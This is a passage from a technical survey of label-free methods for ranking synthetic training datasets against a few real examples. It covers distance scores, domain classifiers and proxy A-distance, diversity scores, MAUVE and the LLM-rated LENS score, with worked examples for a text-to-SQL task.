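A public text-to-SQL dataset could give the company thousands of stand-in questions, whereas its staff have written only a few dozen. The larger sample would reduce sampling error, but the public questions would contain none of the company's own vocabulary. The team could estimate d(P, T) by comparing the stand-in questions with the staff's, a check that Liang and colleagues' method doesn't include.

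### Predicting accuracy from distance

Deng and Zheng's *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021) used Fréchet distance to estimate a trained image classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. Deng and Zheng called this problem AutoEval, short for automatic model evaluation.

A distance of 200 doesn't mean anything in percentage points, so they had to learn how distance relates to accuracy. They started with labelled images similar to the training data and made many altered copies of the whole set. For each copy they replaced the backgrounds with a piece of another photograph, then applied three random changes, such as rotation or a shift in colour. An altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels remained correct and Deng and Zheng could measure the classifier's accuracy on every copy. They also measured each copy's Fréchet distance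 from the training data, using the classifier's own internal features as the embeddings. Finally, they fitted a straight line,

predicted accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × Fréchet distance,

and applied it to unlabelled datasets.

On the altered copies, distance and accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 for both a handwritten-digit classifier and a photograph classifier. The line was less reliable on five real datasets. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that uses the distance, the average features and a summary of their covariance as inputs.

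| Real test set | True accuracy | Straight line on Fréchet distance | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photos) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Caltech (photos) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The straight line ranks the three photo datasets in exactly the wrong order. Caltech is the easiest of the three because its objects stand out against simple backgrounds. But those backgrounds differ greatly from the cluttered scenes in the classifier's training data, so the Fréchet distance is large and the predicted accuracy is low. The neural network does better, perhaps because some of the altered copies also combine simple backgrounds with high accuracy.

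Deng and Zheng warn that the method can fail if the real data differ from the training data in ways the alterations don't cover. This would be a serious limitation for text-to-SQL. A team could add typing errors to labelled questions or rephrase them without changing the correct queries, but would struggle to imitate vocabulary it had never seen. The fitted line also applies to only one model, so a team with five trained candidates would need to fit five lines.

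Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *CAME*, object that this approach requires the original training data for every evaluation. They instead train the classifier on a second task, which is to match altered copies of the same image, and predict its accuracy from how well it does this on unlabelled images. In similar tests, success at matching had Spearman correlations with accuracy of 0.95 for digits and 0.96 for photos, slightly stronger than those for Fréchet distance. Developers have to add the second task during training, so the method can't evaluate a finished model.

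### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, question whether distance is a reliable guide to accuracy. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested it on versions of the test images damaged by blur, noise, fog and other effects. Two of these versions had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. Similarly, MMD rose only from 87.63 to 88.35 between another two versions, while accuracy fell from 66.53% to 47.73%.

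These pairs are striking cases from a much larger set of results. Across all the damaged versions, Fréchet distance still had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the same classifier's error. It usually distinguished light damage from heavy damage, but it was much less useful for comparing datasets at similar distances, as a team's best candidates may well be.

A shift in the data that produces a larger Fréchet distance can reduce accuracy less than one that produces a smaller distance. Suppose each image has two features, and a classifier predicts "cat" if the first is above zero and "dog" otherwise. All the cats have a first feature of 0.5 and all the dogs have −0.5. If the second feature increases by 100 for every image, the Fréchet distance is 100² = 10,000, but no prediction changes. If the first feature increases by 0.6 instead, the distance is only 0.36, but every dog's first feature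 rises to 0.1, so the classifier labels every dog a cat. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Large networks have many more features that can change without affecting the answer. In Xie and colleagues' example, a ResNet-50 calculates ten class scores from the 2,048 features in its last layer. The features can therefore move in at least 2,038 independent directions without changing any score. Fréchet distance counts movement in these directions as much as movement in the few that do change the scores.

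The same thing can happen when a team compares training datasets. If every synthetic question begins with "Could you please tell me" and the staff never write that way, the distance between the synthetic questions and the staff's questions may be large, even though the phrase doesn't affect the correct query. Changing "more than 90 days" to "at least 90 days" would barely move a question's embedding, but it changes the correct query.

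### The dispersion score

Xie and colleagues propose a score that uses the model's predictions and doesn't require the training data. They run the trained classifier on the unlabelled images and group the images by predicted class. They then measure how far the centres of these groups lie from the centre of all the images. If there are k classes, m_j images in group j, a group centre μ_j and an overall centre μ, the *dispersion score* is

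S = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ).

A high score means the model places the images in widely separated groups. When damage to the images makes them harder to recognise, the groups move closer together and the score falls.

Xie and colleagues fitted a straight line between each score and the classifier's error on damaged versions of three image collections. R², the share of the variation in error that the line explains, averaged 0.96 to 0.97 for the dispersion score and 0.85 to 0.87 for Fréchet distance. The dispersion score also worked well with as few as 50 images. The difference between the two scores was larger for natural shifts, such as the change from photographs to drawings. Average R² for the dispersion score was about 0.85 on PACS and Office-Home and 0.84 on Office-31. For Fréchet distance it was 0.55 on PACS and 0.60 on Office-Home, and no higher than 0.14 for any model on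 Office-31. Guillory and colleagues had also found distances unreliable in 2021.

The dispersion score fails when a model makes errors that leave the groups far apart. Xie and colleagues tested it on images they had altered slightly to fool the classifier. The alterations moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart, so the score predicted high accuracy when accuracy was low. Its predictions were worse than those of the four other methods tested. Grouping the images by their correct labels instead made the prediction error much smaller, but this requires labelled test data.

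To compare different models by dispersion score, a team would need to put their features on a common scale and test every model on the same inputs. If one model's features are ten times larger than another's and its last layer has weights ten times smaller, the two models make identical predictions, but the first model's score is 4.6 higher. Doubling the number of images raises the score by 0.7. The score also requires a fixed set of classes, which text-to-SQL doesn't have.

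### Testing the encoder and the kernel

Chen and Zhong tested five kernels for MMD. For sentiment analysis, the dataset rankings from the linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels all had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with real-task performance. A linear kernel compares only means, so we would expect it to tie with the Gaussian kernel if the Gaussian's bandwidth was very wide, or if the candidate datasets differed mainly in their means. The Laplacian kernel, which falls more steeply at short distances, reached 0.60 on sentiment analysis and 0.51 on text-to-SQL, where the others reached about 0.44. Changing the kernel made almost no difference for images, and on web navigation every correlation was close to zero.

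The choice of text encoder mattered more. Replacing gte-Qwen2-7B-Instruct with BGE-M3 raised MMD's Spearman correlation on sentiment analysis from 0.45 to 0.67. Chen and Zhong take the positive correlations with both encoders as evidence that the score measures real differences between datasets. That seems reasonable, but they needed labels to see which encoder was better. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) calculates Fréchet distance separately with three image encoders. A team without labels could do the same to see whether its ranking changes, but this wouldn't show which ranking was right.

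One way to choose an encoder without task labels is to use matched pairs of images. *SDQM* (2025) compares encoders on real photographs and synthetic versions of the same scenes, and selects the encoder that places the two images in each pair closest together. The encoders differed significantly on this measure. However, an encoder that gave every image the same vector would score perfectly, even though its embeddings would be useless for ranking datasets. A better test would also check that the encoder keeps unrelated scenes apart.

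*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) compares several distances by training medical image generators to reduce the distance between their images and real ones. Training with the full Fréchet distance led to better results on a later task than using only means, only covariances, or either of two other statistical distances. The study also supports choosing an encoder designed for the type of image. These results are indirect evidence for ranking datasets, because a distance that works well for training a generator could still be poor at choosing between finished datasets.

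Fréchet distance is also unreliable with small reference samples. The covariance matrix of a 4,096-number embedding has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 30 real questions are far too few to estimate them. The sampling error inflates the distance by an amount that depends on the encoder. *HistoFID* (2026) measures this effect for six encoders designed for pathology slides and one designed for ordinary images. It splits a set of real images in half, calculates the distance between the halves, and divides all other distances by the result, which makes distances from different encoders comparable. With a single encoder, dividing every candidate's distance by the same number can't change their order, but a team can use the distance between the halves to see how large a distance can arise from sampling alone.

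## Domain classifiers: how easily real and training data are told apart

Distance scores compare datasets with a fixed formula. Another way to compare them is to train a *domain classifier*, a model that predicts which of two datasets an input came from, and count its mistakes. If the classifier can barely tell a synthetic dataset's questions from the staff's, the two sets are probably similar. If it is almost always right, they differ in some way, though the difference may not affect the task.

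### From errors to a distance

The company's team would label each staff question "real" and each question in a candidate dataset "synthetic", shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part of the mixture, and count its mistakes on the rest. It would repeat this for every other candidate. Chen and Zhong train XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on embeddings of the inputs.

The share of mistakes gives the *proxy A-distance*, or PAD:

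PAD = 1 − 2 × error.

Ben-David and colleagues originally used twice this amount, 2(1 − 2 × error), and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) has the same factor of two.

| Error on held-out inputs | PAD | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The factor doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters when comparing scores from different papers. A score of 0.9 means an error of 5% in one version and 27.5% in the other.

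With equal numbers of real and synthetic inputs, PAD is also the rate at which the classifier predicts "synthetic" for synthetic inputs minus the rate at which it does so for real ones. If those rates are 80% and 30%, the classifier's error is the average of 20% and 30%, or 25%, and PAD is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. PAD approximates the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound because that divergence is the largest difference of this kind. Like the divergence, PAD uses only inputs, so it cannot detect wrong labels.

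### The classifier two-sample test

The same procedure can test whether two datasets come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compares the classifier's held-out accuracy with the accuracy expected from guessing. If the distributions are identical and the samples are the same size, accuracy on n held-out inputs averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

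With 30 held-out inputs, the standard error is about 9 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.18 on the PAD scale. The classifier would need to get at least 20 of the 30 right to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the probability of detecting a real difference. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 60%, that probability is about 29% with 30 held-out inputs and 89% with 200.

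In one experiment, the task was to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience. With between 138 and 394 held-out examples, a network with 20 hidden units detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics. A fast version of MMD detected it in only 24% of trials for its worst pair. As with the MMD test, positive results for all five pairs don't show which topics are closest.

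### Predicting how far accuracy will drop

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used PAD to predict how much accuracy a language-processing model would lose on a new kind of text. They trained a separate sentiment model on reviews from each of 23 sources (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and the film site IMDB) and tested each model on the other 22 sources, which gave 506 shifts. They did the same with word-tagging models on eight kinds of English text, which gave 56 shifts.

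For each shift, they fitted a straight line relating PAD to the measured drop on other sources, then used it to predict the drop on the new source. The baseline predicted the average drop. They also tried PAD*, a variant in which the domain classifier uses the trained task model's last layer of features. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Method | Sentiment | Word tagging |
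|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 1.06 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 |

PAD halved the baseline's error for sentiment. For tagging it did worse than the baseline, although Elsahar and Gallé write that all their scores beat the baseline. PAD* did better on both tasks, but it requires a trained model for every candidate, and fitting the line requires labelled data from several other sources. The experiment also tested each model on many targets, while the company has one target and several training datasets.

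*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures across 130 domain shifts in three language tasks. PAD's correlation with the drop in performance ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. It was the best measure for word tagging, but for sentiment several simple comparisons of word frequencies had correlations of about 0.71. Kashyap and colleagues call PAD a reliable indicator, which seems too strong for correlations of this size.

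The results were worse for images. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They fitted lines relating PAD to accuracy on images with artificial noise, weather effects and digital distortions. On other artificial changes, such as blur, the predicted accuracy was off by 5.2 points on average, compared with 32.8 when assuming no drop in accuracy. On natural shifts, which included sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs, it was off by 33.5 points, compared with 23.4 when assuming no drop.

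But across all the models and natural datasets, domain-classifier scores still correlated with the actual drops in accuracy more strongly than any other measures except the confidence-based ones. The lines fitted to artificial changes gave the wrong conversion from score to accuracy. A team that only wants a ranking doesn't need that conversion, so this error matters less when choosing a dataset than when estimating accuracy.

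### When every dataset is easy to recognise

PAD can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 whenever a classifier can separate the datasets perfectly, however far apart they are. Suppose an encoder places all the real questions at 0 on a line, one candidate's questions at 1 and another's at 100. A classifier can separate each candidate's questions from the real ones without error, so both candidates have a PAD of 1. The squared difference of means would be 1 for the nearer candidate and 10,000 for the other.

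Rich features make saturation more likely. In Ben-David and colleagues' word-tagging experiment, a linear classifier with 3 million features separated financial from biomedical text with about 5% error. Synthetic questions written by one language model in one style may be even easier to recognise.

Close to the limit, the order of the candidates is mostly noise. Suppose the classifier's true error is 3% for one candidate and 1% for another, and the team tests it on 30 held-out inputs for each. The team should expect 0.9 mistakes for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the mistakes are independent, PAD ranks the two correctly only about half the time. It ties them 39% of the time and reverses them 12%.

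A weaker classifier or a smaller set of features can make the candidates' scores differ again. Another option is to use the classifier's probabilities rather than its error count, which gives a correct prediction made with 51% probability the same weight as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) bases its test on the probabilities because their odds, multiplied by a known constant, give the ratio of the two datasets' densities at each point. Using probabilities keeps more information, but it helps little if the classifier is almost certain about every input. In that case the team should treat the candidates as tied and use another score.

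### Features that don't matter for the task

A domain classifier uses whatever separates the datasets most easily. If all the synthetic questions end with a question mark and the staff rarely type one, punctuation alone may give a PAD close to 1. With images, the classifier might detect the compression marks in real photographs and ignore the objects. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of newsgroup posts, where a "To:" field reveals the source of a text but is arguably irrelevant to finding names in it.

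They tested this problem by adding one tag to the start of every source review and a different tag to every target review. The tags had no bearing on whether a review was positive. PAD rose to 1.00 for every shift, so the fitted line could only predict the average drop, and its error was the same as the baseline's, 4.35 points. A measure based on the drop in the model's confidence had an error of 2.81 points.

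PAD* was no better, with an error of 4.60 points, even though a sentiment model does not need to keep the tag among its features. Model depth seems to explain this. PAD* was also close to its maximum for every shift with two-layer sentiment models, but it varied again with five layers, perhaps because the deeper layers had learned to discard the tag.

A team can remove obvious giveaways before training the classifier, for instance by standardising punctuation and capital letters, or by saving all images in the same format. It can then look for others by examining which inputs the classifier is most confident about and which features it relies on most, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest. With a linear classifier on word counts, a large weight on "please" would be easy to spot. Deciding what to remove takes judgement, because some giveaways matter. If the staff use product codes that never appear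 in the synthetic questions, removing the codes would lower PAD but hide a real gap in the training data.

### Unequal sample sizes

A team with 30 real questions and 1,000 synthetic ones can get a low error from a useless classifier. Predicting "synthetic" every time is wrong for only 30 of the 1,030 questions, or 2.9%, which gives a PAD of 0.94. The imbalance can also distort the ranking when candidates differ in size. The table shows the results of always predicting "synthetic" with 30 real questions.

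| Synthetic questions | Raw error | PAD from raw error | PAD from balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.1% | 0.54 | 0 |
| 300 | 9.1% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.94 | 0 |

The smallest dataset looks much closer to the real questions, even if the same generator produced all three. Chen and Zhong's formula pools the errors on real and synthetic inputs in this way. For web navigation, they used all the synthetic examples but only 20 real ones.

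*Balanced error* avoids the problem by averaging the error rates on the two datasets. If a classifier misclassifies 12 of 30 real questions and 50 of 1,000 synthetic ones, its raw error is 6.0% and PAD is 0.88. Its balanced error is the average of 40% and 5%, or 22.5%, which gives a PAD of 0.55. *Balanced accuracy* is one minus this error.

The classifier's training data need balancing too. A classifier trained on 1,000 synthetic questions and 30 real ones may learn to predict "synthetic" almost every time. Its balanced error would then be close to 50%, and the candidate would wrongly appear almost identical to the real data. One solution is to give the real questions more weight in training. *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2017) instead draws only as many source examples as there are target examples. With 30 real questions, this leaves out most of the synthetic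 data, so a team should repeat the calculation with different draws.

### Held-out data and repeated splits

A classifier that uses embeddings must be tested on held-out data. With 4,096 numbers per question, a linear classifier can almost always separate 30 real questions from 30 synthetic ones in its own training data, even if both sets come from the same source. Training error would then give almost every candidate a PAD of 1. The team should also keep all versions of a synthetic template on the same side of the split, so that the classifier can't score well by memorising the template.

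Guillory and colleagues trained their domain classifiers on 40% of the data, used 10% to adjust the settings and tested on the remaining 50%. With 30 real questions, the test set has 15, so a single mistake on a real question changes a balanced PAD by 0.07. Repeating the split and averaging the results reduces the effect of a lucky split, but it doesn't make the 30 questions more representative.

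In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) combine several of these remedies in a method for evaluating generated data. They calculate balanced accuracy over repeated resamples and report the median and the spread. They convert each accuracy *a* into a score of 1 − 2|*a* − 0.5|, which is 1 for guessing and 0 for perfect separation. The absolute value is a drawback with small samples because it counts chance results below 50% as evidence of a difference. For two identical distributions and 30 held-out inputs, the score would average about 0.85 instead of 1.

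### How strong the classifier should be

The classifier's strength can affect the ranking, because one that is too weak misses differences and one that is too strong may separate every candidate perfectly from the real data. In the earlier question-difficulty example, the real questions are split between 0 and 2, candidate A's are all at 1, and candidate B's are split between 0 and 2.4.

A classifier with a single cut-off has an error of at least 25% when separating either candidate from the real questions, so both have a PAD of 0.5. A classifier with two cut-offs can also pick out the middle of the range. It separates A perfectly, for a PAD of 1, but B stays at 0.5 because its questions at 0 are identical to real ones. Choosing the candidate with the lower PAD therefore selects B with two cut-offs and gives a tie with one.

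Stronger classifiers also need more training data, which leaves less for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between detecting complicated differences and measuring the error precisely. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* uses both a linear classifier and a deeper network to calculate PAD. A team could do the same and check whether the ranking of its candidates changes. It should also avoid classifiers that give every candidate nearly the same error.

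PAD also depends on the features. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) introduces features that worked well for transferring models between domains on four datasets. With these features, PAD rose on a spam dataset and fell on a Reuters news dataset. A lower PAD is therefore not a reason to prefer one encoder over another.

The number of real inputs may matter more than any of these settings. For Chen and Zhong's app-store database, PAD's Spearman correlation with real-task performance was −0.20 with 25 real questions, 0.43 with 30 and 0.68 with 50, each averaged over five random samples. MMD's correlation rose only from 0.40 with 25 questions to 0.57 with 50. Unlike MMD, PAD needs real questions to train a classifier as well as to measure the result, and Kashyap and colleagues recommend it only when there are enough examples to train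 the classifier.

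## Diversity scores and comparisons made by language models

Diversity scores use only the candidate dataset, so unlike domain classifiers, they need no real questions. MAUVE and LENS do use the real questions. MAUVE compares how often different kinds of text appear in the candidate dataset and in the real questions, and LENS replaces the trained classifier with language models that read the data.

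### Mean distance to medoid

*Mean distance to medoid*, or MDM, measures how widely a dataset's embeddings are spread. A medoid is the most central item in a group, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. Chen and Zhong sort a candidate's n embeddings into K clusters, find the medoid of each cluster, and average every item's distance to its own cluster's medoid:

MDM = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − medoid_k‖.

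Some methods rank the candidates by diversity score, from highest to lowest. The rationale is that generators often produce the same few kinds of example, and a model trained on a narrow range of inputs will do badly on real inputs outside it.

The MDM formula uses no real data, so a dataset gets the same score whether the team's questions are about bank customers or hospital patients. Any correlation between MDM and real-task performance therefore reflects a property of the candidates alone. MDM's average correlation for text-to-SQL rose slightly, from 0.47 with 25 real questions to 0.50 with 50. The extra questions can't explain this rise, although Chen and Zhong write that more real questions strengthened the correlations for all their scores.

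A dataset can also score high when its questions don't make sense. If typing errors and random words double every distance between its embeddings, MDM doubles too. Like PAD, MDM can't detect wrong SQL queries.

The number of clusters can also change the ranking. Suppose an encoder turns each question into a single number, and one candidate has questions at 0, 0, 10 and 10, while another has questions at 0, 1, 2 and 3. With one cluster, MDM is 5 for the first candidate and 1 for the second. With two clusters, every question in the first candidate coincides with a medoid, so its MDM falls to 0, while the second candidate's is 0.5. With several clusters, MDM measures the spread within groups but not the distance between them. In Chen and Zhong's sentiment experiment, using 3, 5, 10 or 20 clusters made almost no difference, so those embeddings probably didn't form a few tight groups.

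Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that a diversity score that predicts performance well may be measuring something else that helps performance instead of diversity. For example, a stronger language model might write questions that are both more varied and more accurate.

Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures. They divide diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how evenly its items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of five datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which only that component increased. They then checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. Cluster inertia, which adds up squared distances to cluster centres and so resembles Chen and Zhong's version of MDM, had an average Spearman correlation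 of 0.85 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for the best measure. Average distance between all pairs of items, which is very commonly used, did much worse. No measure responded to only one component, and some results changed with the encoder.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng introduced another diversity score in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates the effective number of distinct items in a dataset. A thousand copies of one question score 1, and a thousand completely unrelated questions score 1,000.

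The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n, add up to 1. They show how evenly the dataset's variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

Suppose a dataset contains two unrelated pairs of questions, and the questions in each pair are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so the score is 2.8, a little more than the two distinct questions a person would count. If a faulty program replaces one paraphrase with gibberish that resembles none of the other questions, the score rises to 3.3.

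*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) applies a version of the score to 73 websites and gets 12.0, so the sites are about as diverse as 12 completely different designs. The result depends on what the encoder receives, and the score rose to as much as 16.3 when the researchers cropped the pages to the top part.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that makes the score more sensitive to rare items when it is low and to duplicates when it is high. The paper recommends using a separate measure of quality alongside the score, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality ratings into the score itself. Either approach would penalise gibberish, but the team would first need a way to rate each question. The team should also draw equal-sized samples from its candidates, since the score can't exceed the number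 of items.

Liang and colleagues tested Vendi scores from two encoders as predictors of training value. They found that existing diversity and quality scores either worked in only a few fields or had a relationship with training value that changed direction between fields and models.

### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE to measure how closely machine-written text matches human text. They distinguish between two errors a generator can make, which are writing text that people would be unlikely to write and failing to produce some of the text that people do write. The same errors can occur in a synthetic dataset, and Chen and Zhong use MAUVE to rank candidates.

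The method first turns all the real and synthetic texts into embeddings and sorts them together into clusters, a step called quantisation. It then calculates the share of each dataset that falls in each cluster. P is the set of shares for the real texts, and Q is the set for the synthetic texts. The example below has three clusters.

| | Customers | Loans | Parking permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions (P) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
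| Candidate A (Q) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate B (Q) | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Candidate A lacks half of what the staff ask about, and half of candidate B is irrelevant.

The next step measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q_j log(Q_j / P_j), where j runs over the clusters. KL(Q‖P) is large when the synthetic data contain unrealistic text, and KL(P‖Q) is large when they lack some of the real text. But either becomes infinite if one dataset has items in a cluster where the other has none, as happens with both candidates here. MAUVE therefore compares each dataset with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. (This λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1.) Each value of λ gives one point,

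(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R))),

where c is a scaling constant. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve that shows the trade-off between the two errors. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 if the cluster shares are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

With c = 5, both candidates score about 0.28. Swapping P and Q only reflects the curve, so a candidate that misses half the real data gets the same score as one that is half irrelevant. A model might learn to ignore the irrelevant parking questions, but it can't learn anything about loans from candidate A. The team can see this difference in the cluster shares, but not in the final score.

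Unlike the diversity scores, MAUVE can penalise gibberish, because a cluster of gibberish would contain no real questions. It can still miss differences within a cluster. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, compared one set of human texts with altered versions of another. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the score, although shuffling the words changed it greatly. They also found that simpler divergences calculated from the same clusters agreed with human judgements of quality slightly better than MAUVE did, so MAUVE's success seems to come mainly from the clustering. This is a concern for text-to-SQL, where changing "more than" to "at least" changes the correct query but probably not the cluster.

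Small samples are a bigger problem. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) recommends at least 1,000 texts from each distribution and warns that the score may not separate texts shorter than 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. With fewer samples, scores tend to be too high and vary more between runs. The upward bias wouldn't change the candidates' order if it affected them all equally, but the extra variation could. In Chen and Zhong's text-to-SQL tests, MAUVE's average Spearman correlation with real-task performance was 0.23 using 25 real questions and 0.55 using 30.

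### How LENS works

All the scores described so far, apart from some simple word counts, reduce each input to an embedding. Chen and Zhong developed LENS, short for LLM-Evaluated Normalized Score, for inputs where an embedding may lose too much information, such as the long records of an agent navigating a website. They modelled it on domain classifiers, so a candidate scores well if its inputs are hard to distinguish from real ones. The algorithm has six steps.

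1. Show a reasoning model equal numbers of real and synthetic inputs. It writes a rubric with up to ten points on what the two sets have in common, and lists of how the synthetic inputs differ from the real ones and how the real ones differ from the synthetic.
2. Give a second model one input at a time, along with the similarities and one list of differences. Ask it to rate from 0 to 4 how likely the input is to come from the real dataset, then how likely it is to come from the synthetic one. Repeat with the other list, for four ratings per input.
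3. Average each of the four ratings over the real inputs to get four baselines, and divide each synthetic input's ratings by them.
4. For each list, divide the normalised "real" rating by the sum of the normalised "real" and "synthetic" ratings.
5. Average the results for the two lists. This is the synthetic input's score.
6. Score each real input the other way round, by how well it passes for synthetic, using the synthetic inputs' average ratings as baselines. The candidate's LENS score is the average over all inputs, real and synthetic.

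Chen and Zhong used DeepSeek-R1 to write the rubrics for text and Qwen2.5 models to do the rating. The text-to-SQL rubrics came from 30 real and 30 synthetic questions. In the web-navigation experiment, one rubric point for the site Wolfram Alpha was that one dataset's tasks mostly involved looking up data, such as moon phases, while the other's involved applying calculation to problems. An embedding might not capture this distinction.

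### One question through the normalisation

Take the synthetic question "Could you please tell me which branches lost customers last spring?" The ratings and baselines in this table are invented.

| | List 1: how synthetic differs from real | List 2: how real differs from synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating as real | 3 | 2 |
| Real questions' average rating as real | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Normalised "real" rating | 1.0 | 0.8 |
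| Rating as synthetic | 3 | 3 |
| Real questions' average rating as synthetic | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Normalised "synthetic" rating | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| "Real" share | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 | 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40 |

The question's score is the average of 0.33 and 0.40, or about 0.37. A question with exactly the baseline ratings would score 0.5, so this one looks somewhat more synthetic than a typical real question.

Dividing by the baselines corrects for *score bias*, a model's tendency to give certain ratings more often than others. With the first list, the question's raw scores tie at 3 for both labels. But real questions average only 1.5 for the synthetic label, so a 3 is strong evidence that this question is synthetic.

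Comparing the two labels corrects for *label bias*. A model may rate the same input "very likely" to be real and "very likely" to be synthetic, which can't both be true. Step 4 turns the two ratings into shares that add up to 1.

The two lists account for *order bias*, which means that a model may answer differently when asked how A differs from B than when asked how B differs from A. Here the order changes the result from 0.33 to 0.40, and averaging the two results gives each order equal weight.

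These corrections can't help if the second model can't tell the datasets apart. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, asked two language models whether samples of 20 table rows were real or synthetic. Llama 3.1 8B called 98.3% of the samples real for one census dataset and every sample synthetic for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in the settings they report for the first dataset, though each setting had only 11 or 12 trials. Both models are now well behind the best available. If a LENS rater gave every input the same ratings, every normalised rating would be 1 and every score 0.5. The candidates would then tie, and all would appear indistinguishable from real data. A team should therefore check that its rater can recognise an obviously unrealistic dataset.

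LENS may also fail to detect missing content. If a candidate contained 1,000 synthetic versions of one realistic question, the rubric might mention the repetition, but the rater would see one question at a time, and each would look real. The staff's other questions would stand out as different, but they would barely affect the score, because 30 real questions would make up only 3% of the final average.

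When Chen and Zhong combined LENS with MDM, a diversity score, the correlation with performance fell steadily as they gave LENS more weight. Their best mixtures for text-to-SQL included both, along with other scores, but they found those weights using the true results.

### What the ablations found

Chen and Zhong tested several parts of LENS separately. The table gives the Spearman correlation with real-task performance for each rating model, before and after the normalisation steps. They ran GPT-4.1 only on sentiment because of its cost.

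| Rating model | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | Text-to-SQL, before | Text-to-SQL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Granite-8B | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Granite-4.0 (32B) | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
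| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | – | – |

Normalisation helped five of the seven models on text-to-SQL but hurt six of the eight on sentiment, often by a lot. These results don't support Chen and Zhong's description, in their main text, of its benefit as consistent. In an appendix, they suggest that stronger models are already well calibrated for simple tasks, so normalisation only adds noise. This doesn't explain why normalisation also hurt Ministral-8B, one of the smallest models.

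Larger raters did better within the Qwen family. The pattern was weaker outside it, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation after normalisation. A team without labels could not tell which rater to trust.

The rubric helped a little. On sentiment, it raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.25 with the 7B Qwen model and from 0.32 to 0.38 with the 32B one. The number of points in the rubric mattered more. With the 7B model, the correlation on sentiment was 0.14 with five points, 0.25 with ten and −0.06 with fifteen. On text-to-SQL, it was 0.38 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with fifteen. Chen and Zhong recommend ten as a compromise.

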